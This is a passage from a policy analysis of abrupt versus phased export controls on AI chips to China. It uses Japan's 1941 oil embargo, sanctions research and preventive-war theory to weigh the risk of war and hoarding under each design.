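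China's conduct since 2022 fits this second account better. It has built up its own industry and rejected foreign chips, which would be odd for a country planning to fight before 2030. This is only mildly reassuring, because if Pham and Scholten are right, China would stay calm in the early years of denial, while it still depends on foreign suppliers, and the risk would rise as Huawei and CXMT succeed. They estimate that China will not have a working extreme-ultraviolet machine before 2030. Their advice to limit the controls assumes that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over time. They concede that someone who thought war was likely soon might prefer to keep the technological edge.

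American efforts to deter China could also create a closing window. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, warns that more such efforts may encourage Beijing to use force before its prospects worsen. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes how chip controls, Chinese import limits and invasion drills can each look defensive to the side behind them and offensive to the other. If China became more aggressive, it would be hard to tell how much the chip controls had contributed.

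### What analysts expect

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. During a pause, the coalition would be closer to such a monopoly than the target would be, so the finding suggests paying at least as much attention to what the coalition would do if chip denial failed as to what the target would do if chip denial succeeded.

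The paper's argument depends on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, the losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The pace of chip denial mainly affects the first. It has little effect on the losses China would expect from attacking a nuclear power, which are the strongest reason for restraint. But it could make leaders more likely to think conflict is inevitable. Chinese officials who already think so could use each yearly restriction as a new argument, or a single abrupt cut as one very strong argument.

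*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, expects much more conflict, forecasting that great powers will sabotage any rival that races for superintelligence. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on the power plants that supply them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to guard advanced chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from rogue actors. If a coalition applied that advice to China, it would be denying chips to a state that they already expect to attack data centres, which takes very few chips.

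*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, challenged the proposal and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Mazarr's alternative, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, relies on mutual restraint and reassurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States harder to hurt, rather than racing or restricting progress. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that the coercive state is the one seeking total dominance, and argues for assuming that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's importance as American ones.

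That last assumption matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near. Defense One (2025) reported that Chinese state media were increasingly taking up forecasts of AGI by 2029, which shows that the idea is permitted but not that the leadership believes it. The H200s left in Hong Kong suggest that the leadership is not convinced AGI will decide the century. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, but warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if it comes to believe that a race is under way.

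*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks at one extreme of the debate and Burdette at the other, and explains why the pressure to act may be modest. To fear for its survival, a government has to believe that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, that the United States will get there, and that it would then use the advantage to crush its rivals. A Chinese leader who gave each of these even odds, assuming the ones before it held, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. A leader who also expected China to catch up later would worry even less. However, RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out in its abstract that uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially powerful, though it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

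Americans talk openly about closing windows. Anthropic, in an essay on the AI race to 2028, urges tighter chip controls because the chance to lock in a lead may not last. The USCC says the opportunity to keep deterrence over Taiwan effective is shrinking. A Chinese planner could infer from these statements that the United States feels hurried, and might start to hurry in response.

### What four calm years can prove

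The controls have tightened for just over four years. In that time China has not gone to war or, as far as outsiders know, started a crash programme, but this does not prove that gradual denial is safe.

Four years without a grave crisis is weak evidence that gradual denial carries little risk. Suppose an analyst in October 2022 thought it equally likely that the yearly risk of such a crisis under gradual denial was 1% or 10%. The chance of four calm years was 96% at the lower risk and 66% at the higher, so the analyst should now favour the 1% estimate by only about three to two.

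The record is also biased towards steps that China would tolerate. Washington dropped the affiliates rule when it met serious resistance, and may have shelved other rules because officials expected the same. We can infer little from the controls still in force about how China would respond to a coalition that refused to back down.

The denial was never close to complete. China could buy some kind of Nvidia chip for most of the period, rent better ones abroad and stock up on what it could not make. Outsiders also cannot rule out a secret crash programme, because a data centre training its models would look the same from a satellite as one answering customers' questions.

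American policy was inconsistent as well as gradual, and the inconsistency may have done more than the gradualness to keep China calm. Washington lifted its restrictions on chip design software in July 2025, allowed H20 sales to resume that summer and licensed the H200 the following January. Chinese officials who lost access to a product could reasonably hope to get it back at the next round of talks. In Copeland's theory, that hope matters more than the current volume of trade. It also directly reduces the decline China expects, which weakens the case for preventive war. A coalition enforcing a pause would want China to believe that it would get no chips until it joined. Even if the coalition tightened controls as slowly as the United States has since 2022, China would have much less reason to wait for them to be relaxed.

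## The oil embargo on Japan as a test

China has never faced a chip cutoff that was both complete and certain to last until it gave in, but Japan faced something close to that with oil. From 1938 the United States restricted its trade with Japan in small steps, and in the summer of 1941 it cut off the oil almost overnight. Japan, which had built up a large oil reserve, attacked Pearl Harbor a little over four months later. The case combines gradual restrictions, a stockpile and an abrupt cutoff, and records survive of the meetings where Japan's leaders chose war.

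### From small steps to a full cut-off

After Japan invaded China in 1937, the United States at first responded mildly. In 1938 the State Department advised banks not to extend credit to Japanese businesses, according to Defense Media Network, and in July 1939 Washington gave notice that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty. According to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), President Roosevelt banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel and some grades of steel and scrap iron in July 1940. Washington extended the ban to all scrap iron in September, to iron ore and steel in December, and to copper, nickel and zinc in January 1941, and then added more goods almost every week.

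The aviation fuel ban covered only the very best grades and left most oil alone, although oil was what Japan needed most. Japan imported 90% of its supply, at least three-quarters of that from the United States. In the spring of 1941, Yost told State Department colleagues in a memo, *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, that the department had licensed 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan since the ban, more than twice Japan's normal annual imports from all countries. Most of this gasoline was good enough for aircraft or needed only simple processing, and many applicants openly wrote that it was for the Japanese army or navy. The ban's octane limit had much the same flaw as the chip limits of 2022, which let Nvidia sell China accelerators that fell just below the threshold.

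American officials deliberately held back from a full embargo because they feared it would push Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, which had the nearest large oilfields. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explains that the American armed forces were also not ready to fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. Washington used the two years it gained to rearm and to strengthen the Philippines.

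Japan negotiated with the Dutch to buy more oil, but the talks collapsed in June 1941. In late July it moved troops into southern French Indochina, partly to frighten the Dutch into selling. Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Netherlands did the same, and Japan's oil imports stopped.

Japan's leaders did not expect the embargo. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a post-war history from the Japanese side, reports that the government and the high command had put the chance of an economic break at fifty-fifty or less. After three years of small steps, they expected another one but had little idea when the last would come.

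Roosevelt wasn't expecting it either. According to Record, he meant the freeze to be a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could tighten now and then, while some oil continued to flow. But under the freeze, Japanese buyers needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend their frozen dollars. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, and other officials who wanted a tougher policy refused every application. Roosevelt found out after his August meeting with Winston Churchill and let the refusals stand. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* suggests that he feared looking like an appeaser, while Record considers his reasons unclear.

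안 (2024), a Korean study of the freeze, describes this as the widely accepted account and credits it to the historians Anderson and Utley. Anderson blamed a "bureaucratic tangle", and Utley agreed that the president and his senior colleagues had wanted oil sales to continue. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy dating from just after the First World War. Japan could not tell whether the embargo was intended. If it was a mistake, a coalition that denies chips through licences could repeat it. Its leaders might agree on gradual tightening while their officials approved no licences, and the target would experience an abrupt cut.

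### How the reserve produced a date

Estimates of how long Japan's oil would last varied widely, partly because they counted different stocks. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), dated three days after the freeze, left out oil already issued to the armed forces. It found enough heavy oil for six weeks of operations, enough ordinary gasoline for ten weeks and enough crude for four to six months. In *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton reports that Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. Record puts the whole reserve at 18 to 24 months of normal use.

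Suzuki, the president of the Planning Board, spoke in early September 1941 at the imperial conference, where leaders presented decisions to the Emperor. He warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians (Suzuki, 1941, *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*).

Suzuki gave a more detailed forecast on 30 October to a liaison conference, the regular meeting of senior ministers and military chiefs. Japan had 8.4 million tons of oil stored at home. The forecast was based on Japan going to war in early December and capturing the southern oilfields within four or five months. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another post-war Japanese history, preserves the forecast's figures, which imply the rates of use in the table.

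| Year of war | In store at start (million tons) | Expected production | Implied use | Left at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

At the end of the second year Japan would have had 11 days' worth of oil left. If its reserve equalled 18 to 24 months of normal use, it was using at least 350,000 tons a month in peacetime, so one month's delay would have used up more than that remaining oil. Suzuki told the conference that if Japan waited until March, it would run short by the middle of the second year and be unable to keep fighting.

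The forecast also shows how much Japan's war effort depended on the stockpile, which would supply 87% of the oil in the first year. With no new production, Japan would have run out after about 16 months. Without a reserve, Japan would have been desperate in August 1941 but could hardly have fought its way to the oilfields.

The shrinking oil reserve helped the military argue for deadlines. The imperial conference in September agreed that Japan would decide on war if diplomacy showed little promise by early October. On 24 September the chiefs of the army and navy staffs asked for a final decision by 15 October. They cited limited supplies, but also growing American forces, the weather, and the need to finish the campaign in the south by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked. Prime Minister Konoe wanted more time. The war minister, General Tojo, refused to make the concessions in China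 that further talks required, and Konoe resigned on 16 October.

Tojo replaced him, with instructions from the Emperor to think again. From 23 to 30 October the liaison conference considered whether to wait until March 1942. *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) records that diplomatic considerations favoured waiting, because by March Germany would have weakened the Soviet Union and stretched Britain further. The military case against waiting was that defences in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies were getting stronger. Air strength there had grown by over 10% in two months, about 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya each month, and eleven new air bases would be ready early in the new year. The conference concluded that war should start in early December at the latest.

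At another imperial conference on 5 November, Tojo warned that Japan would have no oil for military use in two years. "Ships will stop moving," he said. The leaders agreed to fight in early December unless negotiations succeeded, and made the final decision on 1 December.

Oil was therefore one of two trends that made waiting look harmful to Japan, and the other was American rearmament. Record reports that Japan's navy had 70% of the tonnage of the American navy in late 1941 and that Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. The decline came from a shipbuilding programme that Congress had passed in July 1940, and it would have continued even if Japan could have bought all the oil it wanted.

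### The truce that failed

The two governments came closest to relieving the pressure in November. Japan's Plan A was a broad settlement that would have kept Japanese troops in parts of China for years, and the United States rejected it. Plan B, which Japan presented on 20 November, was narrower. Japan would advance no further and withdraw its troops from southern Indochina. The United States would restore trade, supply oil and stop obstructing Japan's efforts to make peace in China, which in practice meant ending its aid to the Chinese government.

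Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, thought that accepting would be "virtually a surrender". But the American military wanted to avoid war for the time being, and officials spent several days drafting a temporary agreement of their own. According to Morton, the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek protested bitterly, and Churchill supported him in a cable. On 26 November Hull instead gave Japan a note calling for its forces to leave all of China. Japan's leaders concluded the next day that war was inevitable.

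A deal was still possible after the Japanese carriers sailed for Hawaii on the 26th, because the war plan required them to turn back if the talks succeeded. But a truce that restored oil supplies would have stopped only the decline in Japan's reserves, not the American military buildup. American generals wanted a truce because it would give them time to finish reinforcing the Philippines. The Japanese had guessed this, and at their October conference they had accused Washington of dragging out the negotiations until its forces were ready.

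Washington could also have stopped the oil again once the United States was stronger, which is an example of the commitment problem. A truce would have been worth more to Japan if it had come with a limit on American reinforcements, or with enough oil to rebuild the reserve. Japan asked for such a limit in August and September but did not get it. But a large delivery of oil would have let the Japanese fleet fight for more months.

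### Why Japan chose war

The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and Acheson believed that no rational Japanese could expect an attack to end in anything but disaster. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the raid on Pearl Harbor, had warned against starting a war with so little chance of success. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, still considers the decision rational in a narrow sense, because it came out of a long and agonising debate "between two repugnant alternatives". American threats had made war look terrible, but the embargo and the terms for lifting it had made peace look terrible too. Nagano argued in September that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and should therefore fight.

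Copeland puts more weight on what leaders expect from trade. According to an H-Diplo roundtable on Copeland's book, liberals think that trade encourages peace, while realists think that dependence on others can lead to war. Copeland's trade expectations theory says that dependence encourages peace when a state expects its imports to continue, but can lead to war when it expects to lose them. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which a country that relies on strategic imports may strike first if its rivals could blockade it.

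Japan fits the theory well. Suzuki told the September conference that he had spent years preparing for a break that everyone realised would come sooner or later. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that such theories do not explain where the expectations come from. Many of Japan's expectations came from its own conduct. Its leaders knew that they could probably buy oil again if they left China, but they considered that too great a sacrifice. Record compares it to giving up their status as a great power.

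The quarrel was much older than the embargo. Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had allied itself with Nazi Germany. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference approved the advance into Indochina and declared that the risk of war with Britain and America would not deter Japan. The army had started training divisions for the tropics in December 1940, and Yamamoto had come up with the attack on Pearl Harbor by January 1941.

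*Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, however, maintains that the navy had made only an extremely rough study of total war against America and Britain by March 1941, and that the embargo "virtually forced" Japan to plan for one. There is an obvious motive for presenting the war as forced on Japan, but the timing of the planning supports part of the claim. The army and navy did not agree on a strategy for the whole southern campaign until August, after the oil had stopped.

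Noguchi (2007), in *Theory of Power Shifts and the Pacific War*, argues that only the shift in power between Japan and the United States can explain why war came when it did. That seems too strong. The power shift explains why Japan's leaders did not want to wait until 1943, but they knew about the American naval programme for a year before they agreed on a war plan. The embargo best explains why they decided within months. Without the dispute over China, probably neither the power shift nor the embargo would have led to war.

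### Whether a slower cut would have helped

The early steps did lead Japan to stockpile. Suzuki reported that Japan had made special purchases of critical materials worth 660 million yen since late 1940, and the Planning Board's July report confirms that it made them in anticipation of a break. Japan bought less than it wanted because it was short of gold, ships and storage space.

Japan gained only a modest amount of oil this way. By the time of Yost's memo, it had received about 4 million barrels of the gasoline that Washington had licensed since July 1940, and a quarter of the 22 million barrels of licensed crude. Together these came to roughly 1.2 million tons, or about two months' use in the first year of the planned war. Some of that was ordinary trade, and Japan had built up much of its reserve in the late 1930s. The phased controls of 1940 and 1941 therefore added to an existing stockpile,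 but they did more to convince Japan's leaders that they would need it.

If Roosevelt had got the policy he wanted, Japan would have continued to receive half its usual American oil. American oil met about 80% of Japan's needs, so half the usual supply would have met about 40%. A reserve of 18 to 24 months would then have lasted 30 to 40 months, until sometime in 1944. Suzuki could not have told the September conference that fuel would run out by the next summer, and Konoe would have had a much better case for continuing to negotiate.

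But the naval balance would have worsened just as fast under a slower oil cut. Japan's leaders would have reached 1943 with plenty of oil and a navy half the size of the American one. If they were determined to fight before then, the slower cut would have postponed the war by perhaps a year and left Japan better supplied when it came.

Even a year's delay could have mattered a great deal. Participants in the October conference expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union, a forecast that looked much worse by the following spring. If Japanese leaders had waited that long, they might have doubted whether a German victory would ever force the Americans to negotiate. The case therefore gives some support to a slower final step, mainly because it allows time for other events to change the target's mind. It gives less support to the idea that gradual denial removes the incentive to act, because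 the side imposing the embargo was rearming all the while.

### Where chips differ from oil

Japan used up oil even when it did nothing, and 16 months of war could have emptied its reserve. A target whose accelerators wore out at 5% a year would still have about 93% of them after 16 months. Only its stored memory and dies would be used up as oil is. For finished chips, the naval balance is a closer parallel, because a target's data centres could keep running for years while its share of the world's computing power fell as steeply as Japan's share of naval tonnage was due to fall.

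Conquest also gave Japan access to the oil it lacked. Financial History (2020) reports that in August 1943 tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels of oil a month from the captured territories to Japan. That is close to 3 million tons a year, slightly more than the October forecast for the second year of war. The plan to seize oil worked for a time, but American submarines later cut shipments to 300,000 barrels a month. A state that captured Taiwan's chip factories could not expect even temporary success, because the factories would soon stop without foreign suppliers.

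The freeze was far broader than any likely chip denial. Record estimates that, together with the matching British and Dutch measures, it destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade. A country without new accelerators can still feed its people, run its factories and fuel its ships. Its leaders would feel as Japan's leaders did only if they believed that AI would decide whether their country remained a great power.

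The terms for relief could also differ. The United States asked Japan to give up territory it had fought over for years, and offered no comparable sacrifice. A coalition could ask the target to accept the same limits on AI that the coalition's members had accepted. Those terms would be easier to agree to, provided the members observed the limits themselves.

Nuclear weapons make the largest difference to the risk of war. Japan's leaders hoped to fight a limited war, holding a ring of islands until the Americans tired of the casualties and settled. Nuclear powers could not count on keeping a war that limited. But Japan's leaders went to war despite poor odds because they thought peace would ruin the country anyway. A coalition that makes peace look hopeless therefore should not rely on nuclear deterrence alone.

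Japan also had no adequate domestic substitute for imported oil. Suzuki told the October conference that Japan's synthetic fuel industry could not produce meaningful amounts in time. China has its own chipmakers and can improve its algorithms, which makes waiting more bearable than it was for Japan. A state that stopped believing those alternatives would work could still start a crash AI programme.

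## Abrupt and phased tightening compared

Japan faced three years of gradual tightening and then a sudden cut, so its case cannot show what either pace would have done alone. To compare the two, a coalition has to rely on arguments about each pace and on research into other sanctions, nearly all of which restricted ordinary goods rather than chips.

### The case for an abrupt cut

The coalition could stop all chip sales at once, without warning. Supporters can argue that this would prevent hoarding, leave the target little time to act before the cutoff takes effect, and replace a series of losses with a single one that is easier to adjust to.

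The controls on China support the point about hoarding well. Samsung's rush of HBM sales depended on a month's notice, whereas the H20 restriction came without notice and left Nvidia with the surplus chips. But surprise only stops purchases the target has not yet made. After several rounds of controls, a target will have stockpiled chips in anticipation of another cut, even without knowing its date, and those stocks give it back much of the time the coalition hoped to deny it.

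Surprise is also hard to arrange. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), a widely cited survey of sanctions since 1914, points out that ambitious sanctions usually need several governments, which take time to agree. Japan and the Netherlands, for instance, were slow to follow the American controls of October 2022. The United States could start alone, because it already requires licences for some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But allies who first heard of the cut from the news might enforce it half-heartedly.

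An abrupt cut leaves the target no time to act before the restriction takes legal effect, but the target could still spend a couple of years afterwards preparing a crash programme with the chips it has already installed.

The argument about a single loss is partly right. In the theory of preventive war, a large loss is dangerous when the declining side sees it coming. Once the loss is complete, that side gains nothing by hurrying. In the worked model, a target that has already become weaker settles for a small share, while one that expects the same drop next year may fight even if the coalition offers everything. But under an abrupt rule, the target learns suddenly of a loss of computing power that will mostly come later. If much of that loss will arrive within a year or two, the target has a closing window in which to act.

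The target might also take a surprise cut for the first move of an attack, and it would have precedents for doing so. Hufbauer and colleagues note that President George H. W. Bush admitted in his memoirs that the 1990 sanctions on Iraq filled the time until he could organise military action. Chinese commanders might respond to a complete, unexplained cut by putting their forces on alert, and the coalition might misread the alert. The coalition could lower this risk by explaining the cut as it took effect and leaving its own forces where they were, though a government planning an attack might do the same.

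### The case for phasing

Supporters of phased denial can reply that the coalition can compensate the target for each small step, talk to it between steps, and stop if things go badly.

Compensation works best if the target believes that the current step is the last. If the target expects four more steps, it will want to know what it will get for those too, and the coalition may be unable to promise this credibly. The coalition could offer more compensation at the start, but compensating with chips would add to the stockpile that it wants to shrink.

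Gaps between steps help talks, as the rare-earth truce of October 2025 showed, but a step can also make the target less willing to concede. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, models both sides as weighing the conflicts they expect later as well as the immediate cost. Hufbauer and colleagues explain that this matters between adversaries because they worry that conceding once will weaken them in the next dispute. A target that expects a series of demands therefore has a reason to refuse even a small first demand.

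The best argument for phasing is that the coalition can stop partway. A coalition that takes a small step can watch the reaction before taking another, as Washington did when it suspended the affiliates rule. After a complete cut, it has no further step to withhold and can only retreat. But stopping also teaches the target that resistance works and makes the coalition's next step harder to enforce.

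Phased tightening also makes hoarding chips profitable. H200 prices in mainland China have risen so steeply that a company that bought early could have sold at a large gain. Each new restriction raises the value of the chips companies hold, so they have a reason to stockpile even without a government order.

Abrupt and phased tightening both encourage the target to make its own chips, but phasing probably helps it more. An abrupt cut gives its government a stronger reason to invest, but Chinese factories have not lacked official support. They have been short of memory and machines, and the time between successive controls lets them buy both.

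### The advice to use full strength at once

Hufbauer and colleagues strongly favor imposing sanctions quickly over tightening them gradually, and advise governments to "slam the hammer". They studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and gave each a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted and another for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By that measure, sanctions succeeded about a third of the time.

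On average, the successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income and lasted 4.4 years, while the failed ones cost 1.6% and lasted 8.4 years. In an analysis of 184 observations, each additional 1% of national income lost by the target was associated with roughly 20% higher odds of success.

Critics object to multiplying the scores, because the analysis is supposed to find out how much sanctions contributed. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the first score, which measures the policy outcome. The cost to the target still mattered, with each 1% raising the odds by about 16%.

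These results favour harsh sanctions over weak ones, but they are little evidence about the effect of speed. The basic analysis has 15 explanatory variables, and none of them records whether the sanctions came at once or in steps. Duration is a poor substitute, since an embargo can begin overnight and last for decades, and successful sanctions tend to be short because success ends them. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that long-running sanctions are more likely to attract a rival power that helps the target, and that this help prolongs them. Cases with such a helper lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the rest.

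Chip denial would also put much less economic pressure on a large country than the successful sanctions in their survey. *Economic Insecurity*, by Bernstein, Meyer and colleagues, examines sanctions from 1920 to the present and finds that restricting imports or exports worth 1% of GDP costs the target about 0.3 percentage points of GDP over five years. At the rate of the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would be worth about 0.05% of China's GDP a year, and losing them would cost roughly 0.015 percentage points. The true cost would probably be higher, because chips are harder to replace than most imports. Even so, it would be unlikely to reach 3.3%, so chip denial has to work mainly through what leaders expect AI to do for their country.

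China is also unlike most of the targets in the survey. In the median case, the sanctioning country's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. Sanctions succeeded in 28% of cases against autocracies and in 19% of cases where relations were already hostile. Hufbauer and colleagues warn governments not to expect much from sanctions on large, stable, hostile autocracies.

The model summarised in Peace Science Digest favours moderate sanctions, which is one reason to doubt that the harshest measures are always best. Another is that the threat of further measures can itself do economic damage, as the sanctions on Russia since 2022 suggest.

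### What buyers and sellers do before a cut

Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, compared threatened with imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009. The study used a gravity model to predict how much two countries would trade from features such as their size and the distance between them, then looked for departures from the prediction. Imposed sanctions reduced trade, but threatened ones increased it. Afesorgbor suggests that companies on both sides may have been stockpiling. The pattern also held for food and medicine.

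Threatened buyers look for other suppliers too. *Winning the War* (Allen, 2019), which used data on 180 countries from 1950 to 2005, found that threatened sanctions raised the target's purchases from third countries by 42% and imposed sanctions raised them by 55%. Much of the switch therefore seems to happen before sanctions are imposed. Advanced accelerators have few other suppliers, so companies in a threatened country are more likely to stockpile parts, rent chips abroad, turn to smuggling or buy from domestic makers.

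Newer evidence on stockpiling is less clear. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, studied complete trade sanctions affecting 795 pairs of countries between 1950 and 2019. Their method lets the effect vary between groups of sanctions and treats the period after sanctions end separately. With this method, sanctions reduced trade by 58%, compared with 38% under the older one. Trade was slightly higher than expected in the years before sanctions, but the difference was not statistically significant. But the data are annual, so a buying rush as short as Samsung's could easily be hidden in a yearly total.

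The best evidence on phased sanctions conflicts with Afesorgbor's. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, matched Russian customs records with the dates on which nine governments restricted each product. About 87% of the restrictions took effect in the first two months after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and earlier trade in those goods showed no sign that anyone had anticipated them. The rest followed in waves until the end of 2023. The governments had held some sanctions back so that they could impose more if the war continued.

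Russian imports of the goods restricted in the later waves fell before each wave, whereas stockpiling would have raised them. Compared with other imports, they were on average 34% lower between the invasion and the restriction and 47% lower afterwards, so most of the fall came while the trade was still legal. Purchases through countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose before the restrictions, which suggests that Russian buyers still wanted the goods and that the sellers were pulling out.

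Russia also lost imports that exporters were still allowed to sell. When one government restricted a product, many exporters in other sanctioning countries sold less of it because their own governments might follow. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the escalation after April 2022 cost Russia nearly $36 billion of imports in 2022 and 2023, about a month and a half's worth. Two-thirds of that estimated loss was in trade that was threatened with restrictions but not yet restricted. A phased denial can therefore reduce supply sooner and by more than its schedule implies, because companies cut sales before they have to.

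Exporters to Russia pulled out early, whereas Samsung sold China as much HBM as it could. The sellers probably acted differently because their alternatives differed. Many exporters had little reason to keep investing in a Russian market they expected to lose, while Samsung had spare memory and few large customers elsewhere. If that explanation is right, a target will find it easiest to hoard goods whose makers depend on its business, such as older memory and some chipmaking machines. Top accelerators sell easily everywhere, and Nvidia's unexplained withdrawal from China looks more like the exporters' early exit from Russia. A coalition that phases in its controls should therefore pay most attention to suppliers with spare stock and few other buyers.

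### Getting a concession and avoiding a war

Hufbauer and colleagues say that sanctions at full strength offer "a better chance to avoid military escalation", but they do not test that claim statistically. They had given the same advice about Iraq, and in December 1990 three of them published an article arguing that the sanctions would work. The UN embargo was unusually quick and almost universal, but Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and the American-led coalition went to war in January 1991.

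By their measure, sanctions can succeed without preserving peace. They count the sanctions against the enemy powers in both world wars as at least partly successful because cutting off supplies helped to win the wars. When the aim was to weaken a rival's military, 78% of the successes also involved force, threats or covert action, compared with 35% of the failures. Drezner (2022), in *How not to sanction*, goes further and says that sanctions in the late 1930s and early 1940s helped to start and widen the Second World War.

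Chip denial could fail to win a concession and still keep the peace. China might refuse to join a pause, build what it could at home and never attack anyone. A scholar who asked whether denial had changed Chinese policy would call that a failure. McCormack and Pascoe argue that sanctions should be compared with what would have happened without them, since a government may use them to keep the balance of power steady. That is fair, but it also lets supporters credit any denial with preventing a war that might not have happened anyway.

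The distinction matters for pace because the two aims favor different approaches. A large, sudden loss puts more pressure on the target to concede, but to avoid war, the coalition wants the target to expect little further loss if it waits. The survey's results for hostile targets suggest giving more weight to avoiding war. Sanctions against hostile governments succeeded 40% of the time when they were meant to weaken the military, but never when they sought a major policy change other than regime change or an end to a military adventure. The survey covers few such cases, but they offer no support for expecting China to give up frontier AI simply because it had lost its chip supply.

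### Four workable designs

A coalition can combine features of abrupt and phased tightening. Four designs seem workable, and they differ in how many chips the target can stockpile, how quickly it loses computing power, how clearly it can see where the tightening will end, and how easily the coalition can reverse course.

A coalition could cut chip sales without notice but keep supplying a small ration. A hypothetical target with 100 units retires 20 a year and makes 10, so a ration of 10 a year would keep its stock at 100. If the coalition had also frozen its own stock, the target's share would not fall, so it would lose nothing by waiting.

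If the coalition delivered the ration every three months, the target could never run off with more than 2.5 units at once. It could stockpile deliveries only by letting its working stock shrink. At the more realistic wear-out rate of 5% a year, the target's own factories would already replace what wore out, and the ration could be mostly spare parts and repairs.

The American rule of January 2026, which caps shipments to China in proportion to American sales, is a rough precedent for a ration. But such a cap would grow as the coalition bought more chips, so a ration meant to hold the target steady needs a fixed cap and a coalition that stops expanding. It also needs automatic licences, because officials who review each application can turn a ration into an embargo, as happened with Japan's oil.

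A surprise cut would leave suppliers with chips they had made for the target. Hufbauer and colleagues write that when Washington cancelled existing contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, the American companies that lost business and their European subsidiaries turned against the policy. The coalition could buy the unsold chips, but would then have to keep them out of use to comply with its own freeze.

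**A published schedule with purchase caps.** Here the target knows when each reduction will come, and a cap stops it from buying everything early. Adding caps to the invented target's original phase-out would prevent that rush but still let its stock grow. A tighter schedule of 10, 7 and 3, followed by nothing, would keep the stock from rising, leaving it at 100, 97, 90.6 and 82.5 in the first four years. The target's share of a paused coalition's computing power would never fall by more than about 1.6 percentage points in a year.

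But a first cap of 10 would be an abrupt cut for a target that has been importing 60. A schedule that prevents hoarding therefore has to start with a surprise. After that, it differs from the ration mainly because it ends at zero, which gives the target's leaders a date to plan around. The caps would also have to take effect on the day they are announced and cover memory, machines and rented computing, or the rush would move to whatever they left out.

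The coalition can make cuts in chip supply depend on the target's conduct. It keeps up a capped supply and publishes a list of acts that would reduce it, such as a training run above an agreed size, the expulsion of inspectors or a blockade of Taiwan. This reverses the now-or-never incentive that a schedule of cuts creates, because the target loses chips by acting rather than by waiting.

Mayer and colleagues compared conditional and unconditional sanctions in their model of Russia and Ukraine, in which the chance of a peaceful settlement in 2021 was 94%. If Western countries had credibly threatened that year to impose their eventual 2022 sanctions if war broke out, the chance would have risen to 97.5%. Threatening the larger 2024 package would have raised it to nearly 100%. Imposing the same sanctions whatever Russia did would have slightly lowered the chance of peace, because Russia would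 have had less trade left to lose by fighting.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because Mayer and colleagues set the model so that the chance of war in 1995 was zero and assumed that Russia would have believed the threat. President Biden threatened further sanctions on 22 February 2022, and Russia launched its full invasion two days later. That threat was too late and vague to be a good test of the design, but it shows how much deterrence depends on the target believing the threat early enough.

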